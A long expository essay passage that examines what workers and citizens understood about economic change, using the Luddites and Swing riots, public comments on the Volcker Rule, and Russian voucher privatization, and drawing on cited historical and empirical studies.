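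In early 1811 knitters in the village of Arnold broke into workshops and removed the jack-wires from frames making cut-ups, which stopped the frames without doing lasting damage. When the hosiers would not compromise, knitters began smashing frames, and by the end of the year hosiers were receiving letters at their houses signed with the name of a fictional leader, Ned Ludd. The Luddites chose their targets with some care. One night in November they forced their way into a house in Bulwell and broke the wide frames but left the standard ones alone, although they also smashed the furniture. In Yorkshire, where Luddites attacked shearing frames, a party destroyed one that James Brook had already taken apart out of fear, but left his hand shears alone.

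This selectiveness is better evidence of understanding than the number of attacks. People who simply hated machinery would not have spared most of it. The knitters knew which practice was undercutting them and which hosiers had adopted it. They understood the charter less well. It gave powers to a company, whose by-laws the Commons had condemned in 1753 as harmful to the trade. Probably no court would have let a crowd use those powers.

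The government treated the attacks as something close to rebellion, and by March 1812 it had made frame-breaking punishable by death. The knitters turned to Parliament, where their leader, Gravener Henson, lobbied for a bill to regulate the trade. A committee examined their case. For its second report, which Luddite Bicentenary's *16th July 1812* (2012) reproduces, it heard witnesses brought by the hosiers. The Commons weakened the bill and passed it to the House of Lords.

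The Lords rejected the bill on 24 July after a short debate, which Luddite Bicentenary's *24th July 1812* (2012) also reproduces. Lord Lauderdale said that a minimum wage would lead employers to dismiss workers when trade was slack, and that it was absurd to ban a cheap product people wanted to buy. The prime minister, Lord Liverpool, thought commerce would prosper more the less Parliament meddled with it. Lord Sidmouth hoped nobody would ever propose such a thing again. All four peers who spoke opposed the bill, though most praised its supporters' motives.

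The peers believed that the knitters had misunderstood economics. The peers may have been right about cut-ups, which helped people who could not afford better stockings. But nobody in the debate suggested that the knitters had misdescribed their own trade. Randall thinks the hosiers benefited from continued violence, including an attempt in April to murder one of them. The outcome therefore does not show what a peaceful campaign could have achieved, although the weavers' peaceful campaign had failed.

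### How much did the Luddites understand?

The historian E. P. Thompson gave the best-known account of the Luddites as people who knew what they were doing. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), he argued that they broke machines as Parliament was abandoning laws and customs that had protected workers and imposing free markets against their will. He thought that some Luddites came close to revolution, and that their movement helped English workers see themselves as a class with its own interests.

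Randall agrees that the Luddites were not blindly hostile to machines but objects to treating them as one movement. In Nottinghamshire they were fighting over piece rates and the quality of stockings. In Yorkshire they wanted to get rid of the shearing frame. In Lancashire, attacks on power looms took place alongside food riots and radical politics, and the first big disturbance in Manchester in April 1812 began with a political meeting. Delegates travelled between the regions, but historians disagree about whether they were planning a revolution or just seeking support for their disputes. Much of the evidence for a conspiracy came from spies. One spy warned a Bolton magistrate of attacks that never happened, though rioters later burned down a large mill nearby.

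Randall's objection affects how much understanding one can infer. A Nottinghamshire knitter could know exactly which frames were ruining the trade without having a view on free markets or any wish to overthrow the government. Thompson's larger claims need evidence of what ordinary Luddites believed, and members of a secret movement had good reason not to write their beliefs down.

Huzzey and Miller object to Thompson's account for a different reason. They argue that he paid too little attention to petitioning because he shared the view of some radicals that it was pointless. Petitioning sometimes worked. In 1816 the Commons received 375 petitions against renewing the income tax in just over a month, and MPs then defeated the government's plan to renew it. Petitioners also helped to end slavery in the British Caribbean and to win political rights for Catholics. The knitters of 1812 were therefore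 not naive to appeal to Parliament, even if taxpayers had a better chance there than workers who wanted a minimum wage.

### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

A much larger wave of unrest spread through the English countryside from 1830 to 1832, when farm laborers and village craftsmen took part in more than 3,000 riots. They burned barns, broke threshing machines and sent letters signed with the name of another fictional leader, Captain Swing. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a laborer's winter income. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much as by hand.

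Historians have also blamed the riots on a bad harvest, Irish immigration, the poor law and news of revolution in France. Some economic historians have argued that workers' fear of machines has been greatly exaggerated. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines made riots more likely. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for farm sales and manufacturers' advertisements that mentioned the machines, and added those listed in government-backed farming surveys. They compared these records with the riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1% of parishes with one.

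That comparison could understate the machines' effect on rioting if farmers who expected trouble avoided buying them, or overstate it if something else encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore needed an instrument, meaning something that influenced where farmers used machines but had no other effect on rioting, and chose heavy clay soil. Early machines were worth using only on wheat, and English farmers preferred to grow wheat on lighter soil. Parishes with more heavy soil had fewer machines, and they had not been noticeably more or less peaceful than others before 1830.

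The calculation compares a parish with no heavy soil and an otherwise similar one with nothing else. On average, the heavy-soil parish had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only through the machines, the effect of one machine is the second difference divided by the first:

0.218 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots per recorded machine

The simpler comparison, without the instrument, gave less than 0.4 extra riots per machine. The newspapers missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned one in only 36 of them. Each recorded machine probably represents several real ones, so a single machine probably caused far fewer riots than the larger estimate of about six. The result is still strong evidence that machines were one cause of the unrest, provided that soil did not affect rioting in some other way.

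The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where laborers could look for other work, as in parishes farther away. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed a lot of common land, which had given poorer families somewhere to keep a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive because the soil method was too weak to use on the smaller groups of parishes. In an earlier summary, *Rage against the machines* (2018), they also found signs that machines led to less unrest where poor relief was more generous.

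None of this measures what the laborers understood. Soil can help explain where a riot happened, but not what the rioters thought was happening to them. The differences between parishes show why a count of riots is a bad substitute for a survey. Two laborers might have understood the threshing machine equally well, but the one who lived near Manchester could take a job there, while the other had no work until spring. Their parishes would have had different numbers of riots for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

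The rioters' behavior is a little more informative. Some asked farmers to destroy their own machines, and broke them only when the farmers refused. Some drove out the local officials who ran poor relief. They evidently had ideas about who could change their situation, and laborers didn't need economic theory to see that machines were doing the work they had done the winter before. It is less clear whether they understood why farmers were under pressure to cut costs, or how Parliament had set the rules for relief.

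### Making factories understandable

Outsiders found it harder to know what went on in a textile mill than on a farm. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in Derbyshire in 1771. Parliament passed laws to protect mill children in 1802 and 1819 but left enforcement to local magistrates, who seldom did much.

In October 1830 the *Leeds Mercury* printed a letter from Richard Oastler, a land agent, who compared the treatment of children in Yorkshire's worsted mills to slavery. Workers and their allies formed local committees to campaign for a ten-hour day. History Workshop's *Petition! Petition!! Petition!!!* notes that campaigners preferred many separate petitions to one enormous one, to show that their support came from different places and groups. In 1832 the MP Michael Sadler chaired a committee that heard mill workers describe long hours, beatings and injuries.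 Mill owners complained that Sadler had chosen the witnesses and had not heard the other side.

In April 1833 the Commons voted, by a majority of one, to ask for a royal commission. The ten-hour campaigners regarded it as a delaying tactic, and many refused to cooperate. Sadler published a protest against its "secret proceedings", because the commissioners took evidence in private. But the commissioners traveled to the mill districts, questioned owners as well as workers, and reported in about two months. They confirmed that children often worked the same hours as adults, and concluded that children needed protection because they were not free to make their own bargains. They also saw that a ten-hour limit for children would shorten the adults' day, since mills could not run without children, and many adult campaigners were counting on this.

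The Factory Act of August 1833 gave neither side everything it wanted. It banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited those under 13 to 48 hours a week and required them to attend school, and limited those under 18 to 69 hours. It also created four paid inspectors, who could enter mills, question people under oath, make rules and impose fines. They reported regularly to the Home Secretary, and Parliament printed the reports. People who had never seen a mill could now read about accidents, schooling and illegal working hours. Karl Marx later relied heavily on these reports in *Capital*.

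Four inspectors and their assistants were too few to watch the more than 3,000 mills. At first they also could not be sure how old a child was, because England had no general registration of births until 1837 and surgeons judged children's ages by their appearance. An Act of 1844 required mill owners to display a summary of the law along with the inspector's name and address. Workers who could read, or knew someone who could, were then able to learn both what the rules were and whom to tell when an employer broke them.

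Employers could still make working hours hard to track. After an 1847 Act limited women and teenagers to ten hours a day, some mills used relays, sending workers home and calling them back at different times. An inspector who found a girl at a machine at seven in the evening could not easily tell how long she had worked. In 1850 a court ruled that relays were legal. Parliament responded that year by requiring women and teenagers to work within the same fixed twelve-hour period, with meal breaks, and extended the rule to children in 1853. Inspectors could then catch many offenders just by checking the time. By 1853 inspectors had been at work for 20 years, and Arkwright's mill was more than 80 years old.

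Unions explained parts of factory life that inspectors mostly did not address. Laws against combinations of workers had restricted unions until 1824. In 1828 John Doherty, who led the Manchester cotton spinners, helped found a society that tried to get mill owners prosecuted for breaking the child labor laws. Later unions specialized in piece rates. Weavers' pay depended on the width of the cloth, the number of threads and several other details, which employers and unions in Blackburn set out in a standard list in 1853. In the 1890s Sidney and Beatrice Webb described how cotton unions chose officials through competitive exams that included difficult arithmetic. An 1891 law required textile employers to tell pieceworkers in writing how they calculated their pay, and the government soon hired Thomas Birtwistle, a weavers' union secretary, as an inspector to help enforce it.

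Newspapers brought the factory question to a larger public, but they had their own interests. The *Leeds Mercury* had many readers among mill owners, and Oastler broke with it in 1831 after it cut one of his letters. Until 1836 a stamp duty of four pence a copy made legal newspapers too expensive for most workers to buy regularly, so many shared copies or listened to someone read them aloud. O'Connor's Chartist paper, the *Northern Star*, sold tens of thousands of copies a week at its peak in 1839.

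These intermediaries left out a large part of the workforce. The 1833 Act did not limit adults' hours, and no factory law of this period limited the hours of adult men. The inspectors had no authority over farms, mines or most workshops, and Parliament did not extend the factory laws to most other industries until the 1860s. People who worked at home, including the framework knitters, were also outside the system. In 1843 more than 25,000 framework knitters petitioned Parliament, which led to an official inquiry into their trade. An 1845 law required hosiers to give them written tickets stating the price for each job. The knitters could now check what a hosier owed them, but many kept paying rent for their frames until Parliament banned the practice in 1874, 62 years after the Lords rejected their bill.

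## Public comments on bank regulation after the 2008 crisis

The framework knitters petitioned Parliament because Parliament made the rules for their trade. Modern legislatures leave much of their rulemaking to agencies, and an American agency usually has to invite public comments before making a rule. After the 2008 crash, members of the public sent more than 26,000 letters about one rule limiting how banks could speculate. Banks and their lawyers also wrote, and the agencies published logs of their meetings, so scholars can compare what each side was able to tell the officials.

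### Telling a bet from a service

The Volcker Rule is section 619 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law signed in July 2010. It is named after Paul Volcker, a former head of the Federal Reserve who championed it. The rule bans banks from proprietary trading, or trading for their own profit rather than for customers, and from owning or running hedge funds and private equity funds. Supporters argued that taxpayers would otherwise pay for banks' failed bets, because the government insures bank deposits and had just rescued several large banks.

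The ban has many exceptions. The Congressional Research Service's *The Volcker Rule* lists several, including hedging risks and owning up to 3% of a fund. The most disputed exception is for market making, in which a bank stands ready to buy and sell so that its customers can always trade. A bank may do this if its trading is "designed not to exceed the reasonably expected near term demands of clients".

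Suppose a pension fund wants to sell $10 million of bonds and nobody else wants them that day. A bank buys them and sells them to an insurance company three weeks later for $10.2 million. The bank has served two customers, but it has also owned bonds while their price rose, as it would have if it had been betting on them. The main difference is the trader's motive, which regulators can't observe, so they had to choose something they could measure, such as how long a bank keeps its bonds or how many its customers usually want.

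Congress left most of these choices to five agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Landy, Hueckel and Kong (2015), in *Things the Media Believe the Volcker Rule Says... But It Actually Doesn't*, count 4,615 words in Congress's law and 2,826 footnotes in the document the agencies issued to carry it out.

### What an agency does with a comment

Federal agencies usually make rules through notice and comment, a procedure set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposed rule with its reasons, and anyone can comment before a deadline. The agency has to consider the comments. It then publishes the final rule with a preamble that explains its choices and responds to the more substantial comments. People or companies harmed by the rule can sue, and a court may strike it down if the agency ignored a serious objection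 or added something the proposal had not foreshadowed.

Comments are not votes. An agency can accept a point that one person made and refuse a request from thousands.

The threat of lawsuits encourages agencies to have a rule nearly finished before they propose it. In Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, law professor Richard Pierce argues that the period before the proposal therefore matters most. Outsiders can rarely see what happens then, but the Volcker Rule was an exception. In October 2010, a year before the proposal, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a new group of regulators, asked the public how to put the rule into effect. The agencies also began to publish logs of their meetings about Dodd-Frank.

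### Eight thousand letters

Most proposed rules attract a handful of comments, but the council received about 8,000 in 30 days. It reported that roughly 6,550 were essentially the same letter and that the other 1,450 each gave an individual perspective. Kimberly Krawiec and three research assistants read those 1,450 for *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (2013) and found that 766 of them were also the same letter with small changes, such as an added sentence about the writer's own hardship. This brought the number of form letters to 7,316, or 91% of all comments.

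The letter came from a campaign by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and two allies. They sent their members a 244-word sample comment with instructions for pasting it into the government's website. It contained more about the rule than most of the letters people wrote themselves. For example, the groups asked regulators to treat any profit from swings in prices as proprietary trading, "plain and simple". Officials could at least have applied this test, but it would have counted the bank's purchase of the pension fund's bonds as proprietary trading, even though Congress had decided to allow market making.

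Another 515 citizens wrote in their own words. Their letters averaged 86 words, and about half were shorter than 50. One consisted of the word "regulate". Krawiec's counts for the main groups of writers show how much longer the other letters were:

| Writers | Letters | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens not using the form letter | 515 | 86 |
| Academics and public intellectuals | 12 | 1,522 |
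| Members of Congress | 7 | 2,651 |
| Public interest, research and labor groups | 14 | 3,465 |
| Financial institutions | 8 | 3,852 |
| Industry trade groups | 26 | 4,027 |

Public interest groups wrote nearly as much per letter as trade groups did. The large gap was between individuals and organizations with paid staff on either side.

Most of the 515 citizens were furious. They called bankers hogs and criminals, and some asked why nobody had arrested them. Hardly any suggested how to interpret the rule, and Krawiec saw little sign that they understood, or cared, what proprietary trading was. Short letters are weak evidence of what the writers understood, because nobody had asked them to explain the term. Their mistakes are better evidence. One person asked the council to "pass" the Volcker Rule more than three months after it had become law. Another, whom Krawiec quotes in The Faculty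 Lounge's *Dodd-Frank By The Numbers*, wanted regulators to "reinstate" a rule that had never been in force. Both may just have chosen their words carelessly, but they seem not to have known what stage the rule had reached or what the council could do about it.

The commenter whose letter gave Krawiec's article its title asked "just how stupid do you think the working class is?" and accused "you big banks" of trying to "screw joe the plummer" within months of the reform (Joe the Plumber had stood for the ordinary worker in the 2008 election campaign). The commenter was right that banks were lobbying to weaken the rule, but sent regulators a complaint addressed to the banks. An official could learn from the letter that at least one voter was angry and paying attention.

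The longest letter, at 19,500 words, came from the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade group for banks and brokers. Among other things, SIFMA objected to how the law defined hedge funds and private equity funds. Congress had defined them by reference to two exemptions in a 1940 investment law, but many other bodies also use those exemptions. SIFMA argued that the definitions would "sweep in entities and vehicles that Congress never intended" to restrict. An official could look up the exemptions, check who relied on them and write an exclusion for anyone the law had caught by accident.

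SIFMA's concern was reasonable. The Government Accountability Office, which conducts audits for Congress, also warned that a strict reading of the definition could affect employee pension funds and companies' ordinary investments in their subsidiaries. But it noticed too that the definition left out some commodity funds as risky as the ones it covered. Banks had no reason to complain about that omission, so it would be raised only by someone who understood the definition well enough to spot it and wanted it fixed.

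### Who met the officials

The meeting logs were more lopsided than the letters. Krawiec counted contacts about the rule between July 2010 and October 2011, and financial firms, their trade groups and their law firms accounted for 93.1% of them. JPMorgan Chase alone had 27, while public interest groups, unions, researchers, Volcker himself and the two senators who had sponsored the rule had 31 combined. Krawiec counted each organization at a joint meeting separately, so there were fewer meetings than contacts. The head of Goldman Sachs met the chair of the SEC with no other bank present, while four unions shared one meeting with SEC officials. No private citizens attended any meeting.

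Lippmann counted on rival advocates to expose one another's interests, and some financial firms could have done so. Hedge funds might have welcomed a ban on competition from banks, but they asked regulators to let banks keep investing in them. Large investors stood to gain if banks stopped trading against their own customers, but their main association sent a supportive letter of under 300 words and never met the agencies about the rule.

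The agencies published their 298-page proposal in October 2011, and this time they received 18,450 letters. Krawiec and Liu (2015) found in *The Volcker Rule* that all but 381 were form letters. Private individuals sent 18,109 letters and wrote about 70 of them themselves. Public Citizen had organized most of the other letters from individuals, according to Claypool and Naylor's *In record numbers, public citizens call for strong Volcker Rule*.

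Thousands of people sent form letters asking five agencies for a return to the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which had kept ordinary banking separate from investment banking. Only Congress could bring it back, and the agencies replied that Congress had considered that approach and chosen a narrower one.

### Occupy the SEC

One group of citizens, Occupy the SEC, did write about the details. It grew out of Occupy Wall Street, the protest movement that camped in a Manhattan park in the autumn of 2011. The Nation's *Occupying the SEC for a Stronger Volcker Rule* describes how the group's members met twice a week for months to go through the proposal line by line. They filed a 325-page response in February 2012. According to a statement on PortlandWiki's *Occupy the SEC*, the group answered 244 of the agencies' 395 questions. SIFMA, a securities industry trade group, sent five letters, the longest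 of which was 173 pages.

The members had unusual backgrounds for protesters. Alexis Goldstein had worked at Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch and Deutsche Bank, Akshat Tewary had been a lawyer at a corporate firm, and Caitlin Kline had worked in credit derivatives. Goldstein told Antilla (2012) that for each provision, they imagined they were a bank and asked how they would get around it. Public Citizen's financial policy specialist, who had also commented on the rule, said the group's work had "humbled" his organization.

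One of the loopholes Occupy the SEC found involved repurchase agreements, or repos, in which a bank sells a security and promises to buy it back, usually within days. A repo works like a short-term loan, and the proposal did not count positions under repos as proprietary trading. The group argued that banks could use repos to disguise bets, and that nothing in the record of Congress's debates supported a blanket exemption.

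The agencies took the group seriously. The SEC's *Comments on Proposed Rule* lists a conference call with the group in January 2012, before it filed its letter. Tewary told Animal New York that agency officials who met with members that March asked questions that showed they had read the letter closely.

The agencies issued the final rule on 10 December 2013 and cited Occupy the SEC 284 times. Happening Here (2013), a blog that quotes the Washington Post's report, reports that they cited SIFMA 599 times and Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition of advocacy groups, 179 times. A citation shows only that officials addressed a point, and Tewary said that they had often agreed with Occupy the SEC and often disagreed.

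The group's clearest success concerned the level at which banks must monitor their trading. If one desk holds ten times as many bonds as its customers want, a bank that checks only the total for a large division can miss the excess because other desks hold less. Many banks had asked for monitoring at a higher level, but the agencies chose the individual desk. Goldstein points out in The Nation's *The Volcker Rule* that the agencies cited the group's concerns when they explained this choice. They might have made the same choice without the group's letter, but it gave them a reason they could use. The agencies also cited the group, among others, for the argument that firms outside banking could take over some of the trading that banks gave up.

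It is harder to credit the letter for the tighter limits on hedging. The draft rule would have let a bank hedge its whole portfolio at once, so almost any bet might have counted as a hedge. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades by its London office that it had described as hedging. The final rule required banks to tie hedges to specific risks. Goldstein thanked three regulators for that change. Simon Johnson, an economist quoted in Better Markets' *Occupy Wall Street Offshoot Has Its Day*, also gave regulators and senators much of the credit for the rule.

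The group lost other arguments. The final rule kept an exemption for repos, and it left fund managers' share of the profits out of the 3% limit on what a bank could own. Treasury & Risk's *Volcker Rule Finalized* (2013) reports that banks got a broader exemption for market making than the draft had offered. In the mathbabe post *Occupy the SEC shows us all how to occupy* (2013), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil reports that the group gave the finished rule a C-minus. The group had also sued the agencies for taking so long, but the judge ruled that it lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case.

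### Political will, money and access

Perhaps the ordinary letters did not need to be technical. Officials can hire people to write definitions, and they can see from thousands of angry letters that voters will notice if the rule turns out weak. The history of the Volcker Rule gives some support to the idea that voters can influence a rule without knowing what terms like "market making" mean. Obama's advisers had thought a ban on proprietary trading unnecessary, and the Treasury's 89-page reform plan of 2009 had one sentence on the subject. Then news of bonuses at rescued banks made the public angrier, and in January 2010 the Democrats lost a Senate seat in Massachusetts. Obama endorsed the ban two days later.

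They had much less influence over the exceptions. The bill later needed the vote of Scott Brown, the Republican who had won the seat. He reportedly secured the clause that let banks own up to 3% of a fund, which helped State Street, a Boston bank. The form letters had little influence on the details either, since the agencies turned down their main request. Krawiec studied what people sent, not how it changed the rule, so she leaves open whether the letters made officials firmer in general.

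Signing a form letter also does not show that someone is ignorant. Claypool and Naylor quote a supporter who had worked at Goldman Sachs for 12 years and another who blamed the crisis on a particular combination of securities, credit ratings and insurance contracts. An organization picked these examples to impress its readers, so they show that some people who joined the campaign knew a good deal about finance, but not how common such people were. As with nineteenth-century printed petitions, we can learn little from the shared text about what each signer knew.

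A different objection is that the banks prevailed because they had money and access, and would have done so even if every citizen had understood market making. Pierce, in Jotwell, explains the firms' advantage much as Downs would have, by how much more each of them had at stake than any one citizen did. (He adds that the firms' advantage might do some good if officials lean toward too much regulation, though nobody had tested this.)

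Occupy the SEC had expertise and very little money, so its case comes close to a test of whether understanding alone can influence regulation. Regulators considered its arguments carefully and seem to have accepted some of its technical points, so its understanding had some effect. It also lost on several points that mattered to it, which suggests that understanding was not enough. The test is rough, because the group had allies in the Senate and among the regulators, and some of its proposals may have been worse than the alternatives.

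Money and understanding are also hard to separate, because people with money can pay experts to analyze a rule for them. SIFMA commissioned a study from Darrell Duffie, a Stanford economist, who warned that the rule would make it harder for investors to trade. Krawiec and Liu found 16 commenters who relied on the study and 10 who disputed it. A citizen would have needed training in economics, or help from someone who had it, to dispute the study.

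### The revisions

Banks could still try to change the Volcker Rule after the agencies issued it, so anyone who wanted to defend its details had to keep following them. In 2018 Congress exempted most small banks, and the agencies proposed wider changes. Shearman & Sterling's *Volcker Rule 2 First Major Rule Revisions Proposed* (2018) reports that the proposal was 373 pages long and contained 342 questions for commenters.

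The agencies adopted a revised rule in 2019. The original rule had presumed that a bank was trading for itself if it held a position for less than 60 days. The revision dropped that presumption and added a new one, that a bank was not trading for itself if it held a position for 60 days or longer. Changes in 2020 let banks invest in more kinds of funds, including venture capital funds.

Lobbying is only one possible explanation. Money and Banking's *The Costs of Inefficient Regulation*, by economists who supported much of Dodd-Frank, argues that the Volcker Rule was burdensome and did little to make the financial system safer. But it would have been difficult to hold a protest about the 60-day presumption, because people had to know that it existed, what it did and that five agencies were about to remove it.

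Occupy the SEC did know about the changes and sent letters opposing them in 2018 and 2020. By then Kline had gone to work for Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. Occupy the SEC was still filing comments in February 2026, when it wrote to the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies.

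## Surveys of privatization in Russia and other post-communist countries

Surveys can reach people who would never write to a regulator. In the 1990s, pollsters questioned Russians about a reform that affected every household. The government was giving away much of its industry, and each citizen had to decide what to do with a small piece of it. But to judge whether the reform left people confused, we need to know what they understood before it.

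### What Soviet citizens knew

The best evidence about the years before the reform comes from *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2006), anthropologist Alexei Yurchak's study of the last generation to grow up under Soviet rule. Yurchak collected interviews, diaries and letters. He describes meetings of the Komsomol, the Communist youth organization, where members raised their hands for a resolution without giving much thought to whether its text was true. The vote still kept the local branch in good standing and left its members free to get on with things they cared about.

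Yurchak calls this way of living "being *vnye*", from the Russian for "outside". In a 2022 interview with Meduza, *It's impossible for the system not to change*, he explains that most people worked, studied and voted like normal Soviet citizens but interpreted what they were doing "slightly differently than the state intended". They still took the ideology seriously, and many shared its contempt for money, for example. He does not mean that they were secret dissidents. In *Everything Was For Ever, Until It Was No More*, in the London Review of Books, the historian Sheila Fitzpatrick picks out Igor, a provincial Komsomol organizer who despised the organization's formalism but sincerely believed in its concern for the common good.

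These people had a lot of practical understanding. They knew which phrases to repeat, which meetings they could not miss and how much freedom they could get in return. *Socialist in Form, Indeterminate in Content* (Platt and Nathans, 2011) finds an earlier, less comfortable version of this skill in a 1969 short story. The heroine has had no time to prepare for a compulsory political seminar and gets through it by reciting scraps of doctrine about "antagonistic" and "nonantagonistic" contradictions. Platt and Nathans think that people still found this sort of thing stressful in the 1960s, and that it had become normal by the 1970s.

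Even leaders could misunderstand how the Soviet system worked. Yurchak says that Mikhail Gorbachev, who set out to liberalize socialism, had little idea how much the system had already changed or how easily it would collapse. So if Russians in 1993 could not explain how their economy worked, that was probably not new, but their old skills had lost their value. Yurchak's evidence is a limited baseline because he drew heavily on educated city people and did many of the interviews after the collapse, when they knew the outcome.

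### How a voucher became a share

Voucher privatization worked as follows.

1. From 1 October 1992 every citizen, including children, could collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 rubles. The Christian Science Monitor's *Quiet Start for Russia's Privatization* puts that at about $40 at the time.
2. The workers and managers of each state enterprise chose how much of it to take for themselves. The Moscow Times' *Vouchers Reflect Schism Over Privatization* describes the two most popular options. They could have 25% of the shares for free, or buy 51% for 1.7 times the company's estimated book value.
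3. Officials then offered another block of shares, usually 29%, at an auction where people paid with vouchers.
4. A voucher holder could bid at one of these auctions, buy shares in the enterprise where they worked, hand the voucher to an investment fund in return for a stake in the fund, or sell it for cash.
5. The vouchers were due to expire in mid-1994. In the final week President Yeltsin gave workers buying shares in their own enterprises another month, and the mayor of Moscow declared that vouchers would stay valid in the city until the end of the year.

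The Skvortsovs, a Moscow family of five, talked to a reporter as the program began. According to The Moscow Times' *For a Family, What Is a Voucher Worth?*, they had a spacious apartment in a famous building, and both parents were scientists. "I have no idea what this piece of paper means", said Evelina Skvortsova, who also did not know where to collect it. They planned to give their vouchers to their son Andrei, a partner in an import-export firm, and Andrei planned to wait. (Andrei's five-year-old son wanted to exchange his for bubble gum.)

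Andrei needed to know very little to sell. Street traders quoted a price, and he only had to decide whether it was likely to go up.

Bidding at an auction was much harder. In the simplest kind of bid, the holder agreed to accept whatever number of shares the auction produced:

shares per voucher = shares on offer ÷ vouchers bid

Suppose a factory had 100,000 shares and put 29,000 of them up for auction. Each voucher bought 29 shares if people bid 1,000 vouchers in total, but only 2.9 if they bid 10,000. Andrei could not know the price until the auction was over, so he had to guess how many other people would want the same factory. He also had to guess what the factory was worth, and he remembered visiting some factories that still used equipment from 1907. He asked the reporter whether investors were supposed to visit the director and write down what they heard. If the employees had taken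 51% of the shares, the auction bidders could not outvote them even by voting together.

An investment fund would do this work for him, but then he had to judge the fund. About 600 funds appeared, and some were frauds, as were the pyramid schemes that took people's savings in Romania and Albania in the same decade. Investments promised returns of up to 600% a year. These promises were less implausible than they sound, because consumer prices in Russia rose more than ninefold in 1993, and a saver who earned 600% that year would still have lost purchasing power.

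People who worked at a factory had an advantage because they could see whether it had orders and whether the director was stealing. The older Skvortsovs worked at research institutes, so they probably didn't have this advantage, and the article describes oil, the family's own field, as off limits.

The government did little to help. Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge of privatization, admitted at the launch that it could have done more to inform people and promised a bigger campaign that month. Yuri Leonov, a union leader who opposed the program, told The Christian Science Monitor, "No one really knows what a voucher is and where to invest it." He had reason to exaggerate, but the Skvortsovs were the kind of educated family one would expect to know.

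### What people did with their vouchers

In the spring of 1994, shortly before the deadline, the Public Opinion Fund asked 1,201 people across Russia what they had done with their vouchers. The Moscow Times' *Poll Points to Apathy on Voucher* gives the results, which have a margin of error of three percentage points:

| What people did | Share |
|---|---|
| Put it in an investment fund | 28% |
| Bought shares in the company where they worked | 10% |
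| Bought shares in another company | 8% |
| Sold it | 30% |
| Gave it away | 12% |
| Had done nothing and did not plan to | 12% |

Of the respondents, 46% invested their voucher, 30% sold it, and 24% gave it away or did nothing with it. The newspaper combines the last two groups and concludes that 54% of Russians "did not take well" to the program. This assumes that everyone who did not invest either disliked the program or failed to understand it, which the answers cannot show.

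Giving a voucher away, for instance, often meant giving it to a relative who would use it. Tatyana Mudretsova, 25, gave hers to her mother to invest, and Alla Burakovskaya, 45, gave hers to her father for the same reason. Yeltsin said he had given his to his daughter. These people relied on an intermediary within the family, as the Skvortsovs had planned to. Two of the younger people in the article left the matter to their parents, although Ogburn's theory suggests that older Russians, who had spent their lives under the old rules, should have had the most trouble with the new ones. A Moscow trader thought the parents took charge of the vouchers because they were poorer and took them more seriously.

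Investing is no better a sign of understanding. For *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians*, McLaughlin interviewed people about a decade after the vouchers expired. Andrei Maslov, a postal worker, had taken his family's vouchers to a hall where companies were selling shares. There was "never much information", he said, but he put them all into a Moscow construction firm and never heard from it again. Mikhail Chernyshev had friends who invested in a company that disappeared in the same way, so he sold his voucher and forgot about it. Chernyshev at least got some money, but a pollster would have counted him among the doubters and Maslov among the 46% who took part.

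### Why selling could make sense

Selling vouchers was often a reasonable response to inflation. The jump in prices in 1992 had wiped out most families' savings, and many needed cash for food and clothes. Acting prime minister Yegor Gaidar expected so many people to sell immediately that prices would rise further.

A family did not need to study Russian industry to make this choice. Suppose it could sell its vouchers for enough to buy a month's groceries, or invest them with a one in five chance of eventually getting three months' groceries and a four in five chance of getting nothing. On average the investment would return

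1/5 × 3 = 0.6 months of groceries

so the family should sell, even before allowing for the fact that it was hungry now.

Voucher prices show how hard it was to do better by waiting to sell. The voucher reached 42,000 rubles in March 1994, more than four times its face value. But consumer prices had risen over ninefold in 1993, so someone who sold for 4,500 rubles at the end of 1992 and spent the money at once could buy more than someone who waited for the peak. Anyone who sold at the low point of 3,600 rubles in the summer of 1993, however, did badly, since the voucher then rose nearly twelvefold in less than a year while consumer prices rose much less. Choosing the right time to sell took luck, and civic education would not have helped.

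The sums were also small. By the time of the poll, a voucher sold for about 27,000 rubles, which The Moscow Times compares to the price of a meal at Pizza Hut. Even with a private choice like this one, Downs would expect people to make an effort only if the result is worth it, and a few days spent comparing 600 funds could easily be worth more than the voucher. So low knowledge of the program is weak evidence that Russians couldn't have understood it.

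Still, some of the people who sold their vouchers surely did not know what else they could do with them, and a poll about what people did cannot distinguish them from sellers who had considered their options.

### Asking what a voucher was worth

A survey from the summer of 1993 came closer to measuring knowledge. It was the second round of the New Russia Barometer, a series led by researchers at the University of Strathclyde in Scotland. The *New Russia Barometer II Questionnaire* shows that interviewers asked people whether they had claimed a voucher, what they had done or would do with it, and how much money they thought it was worth. The possible answers to the last question ranged from 1,000 rubles to more than 200,000.

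Asking people what a voucher was worth is better than asking "Do you understand privatization?" because their answers can be compared with the market price. A person who said 10,000 rubles may just have been repeating the number printed on the voucher, at a time when traders were paying less. But someone could also name a high figure because they were optimistic about Russian industry, which would be an opinion rather than an error.

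The interviewers also asked whether privatization would make a few people rich or keep power in the hands of enterprise managers, and whether a voucher could give its holder any influence over management at work. They asked where people would go for good advice about vouchers, with choices including television, friends, the boss and the savings bank. These questions cover practical understanding and expectations fairly well, but not how an auction turned vouchers into shares or which official to complain to if a fund vanished.

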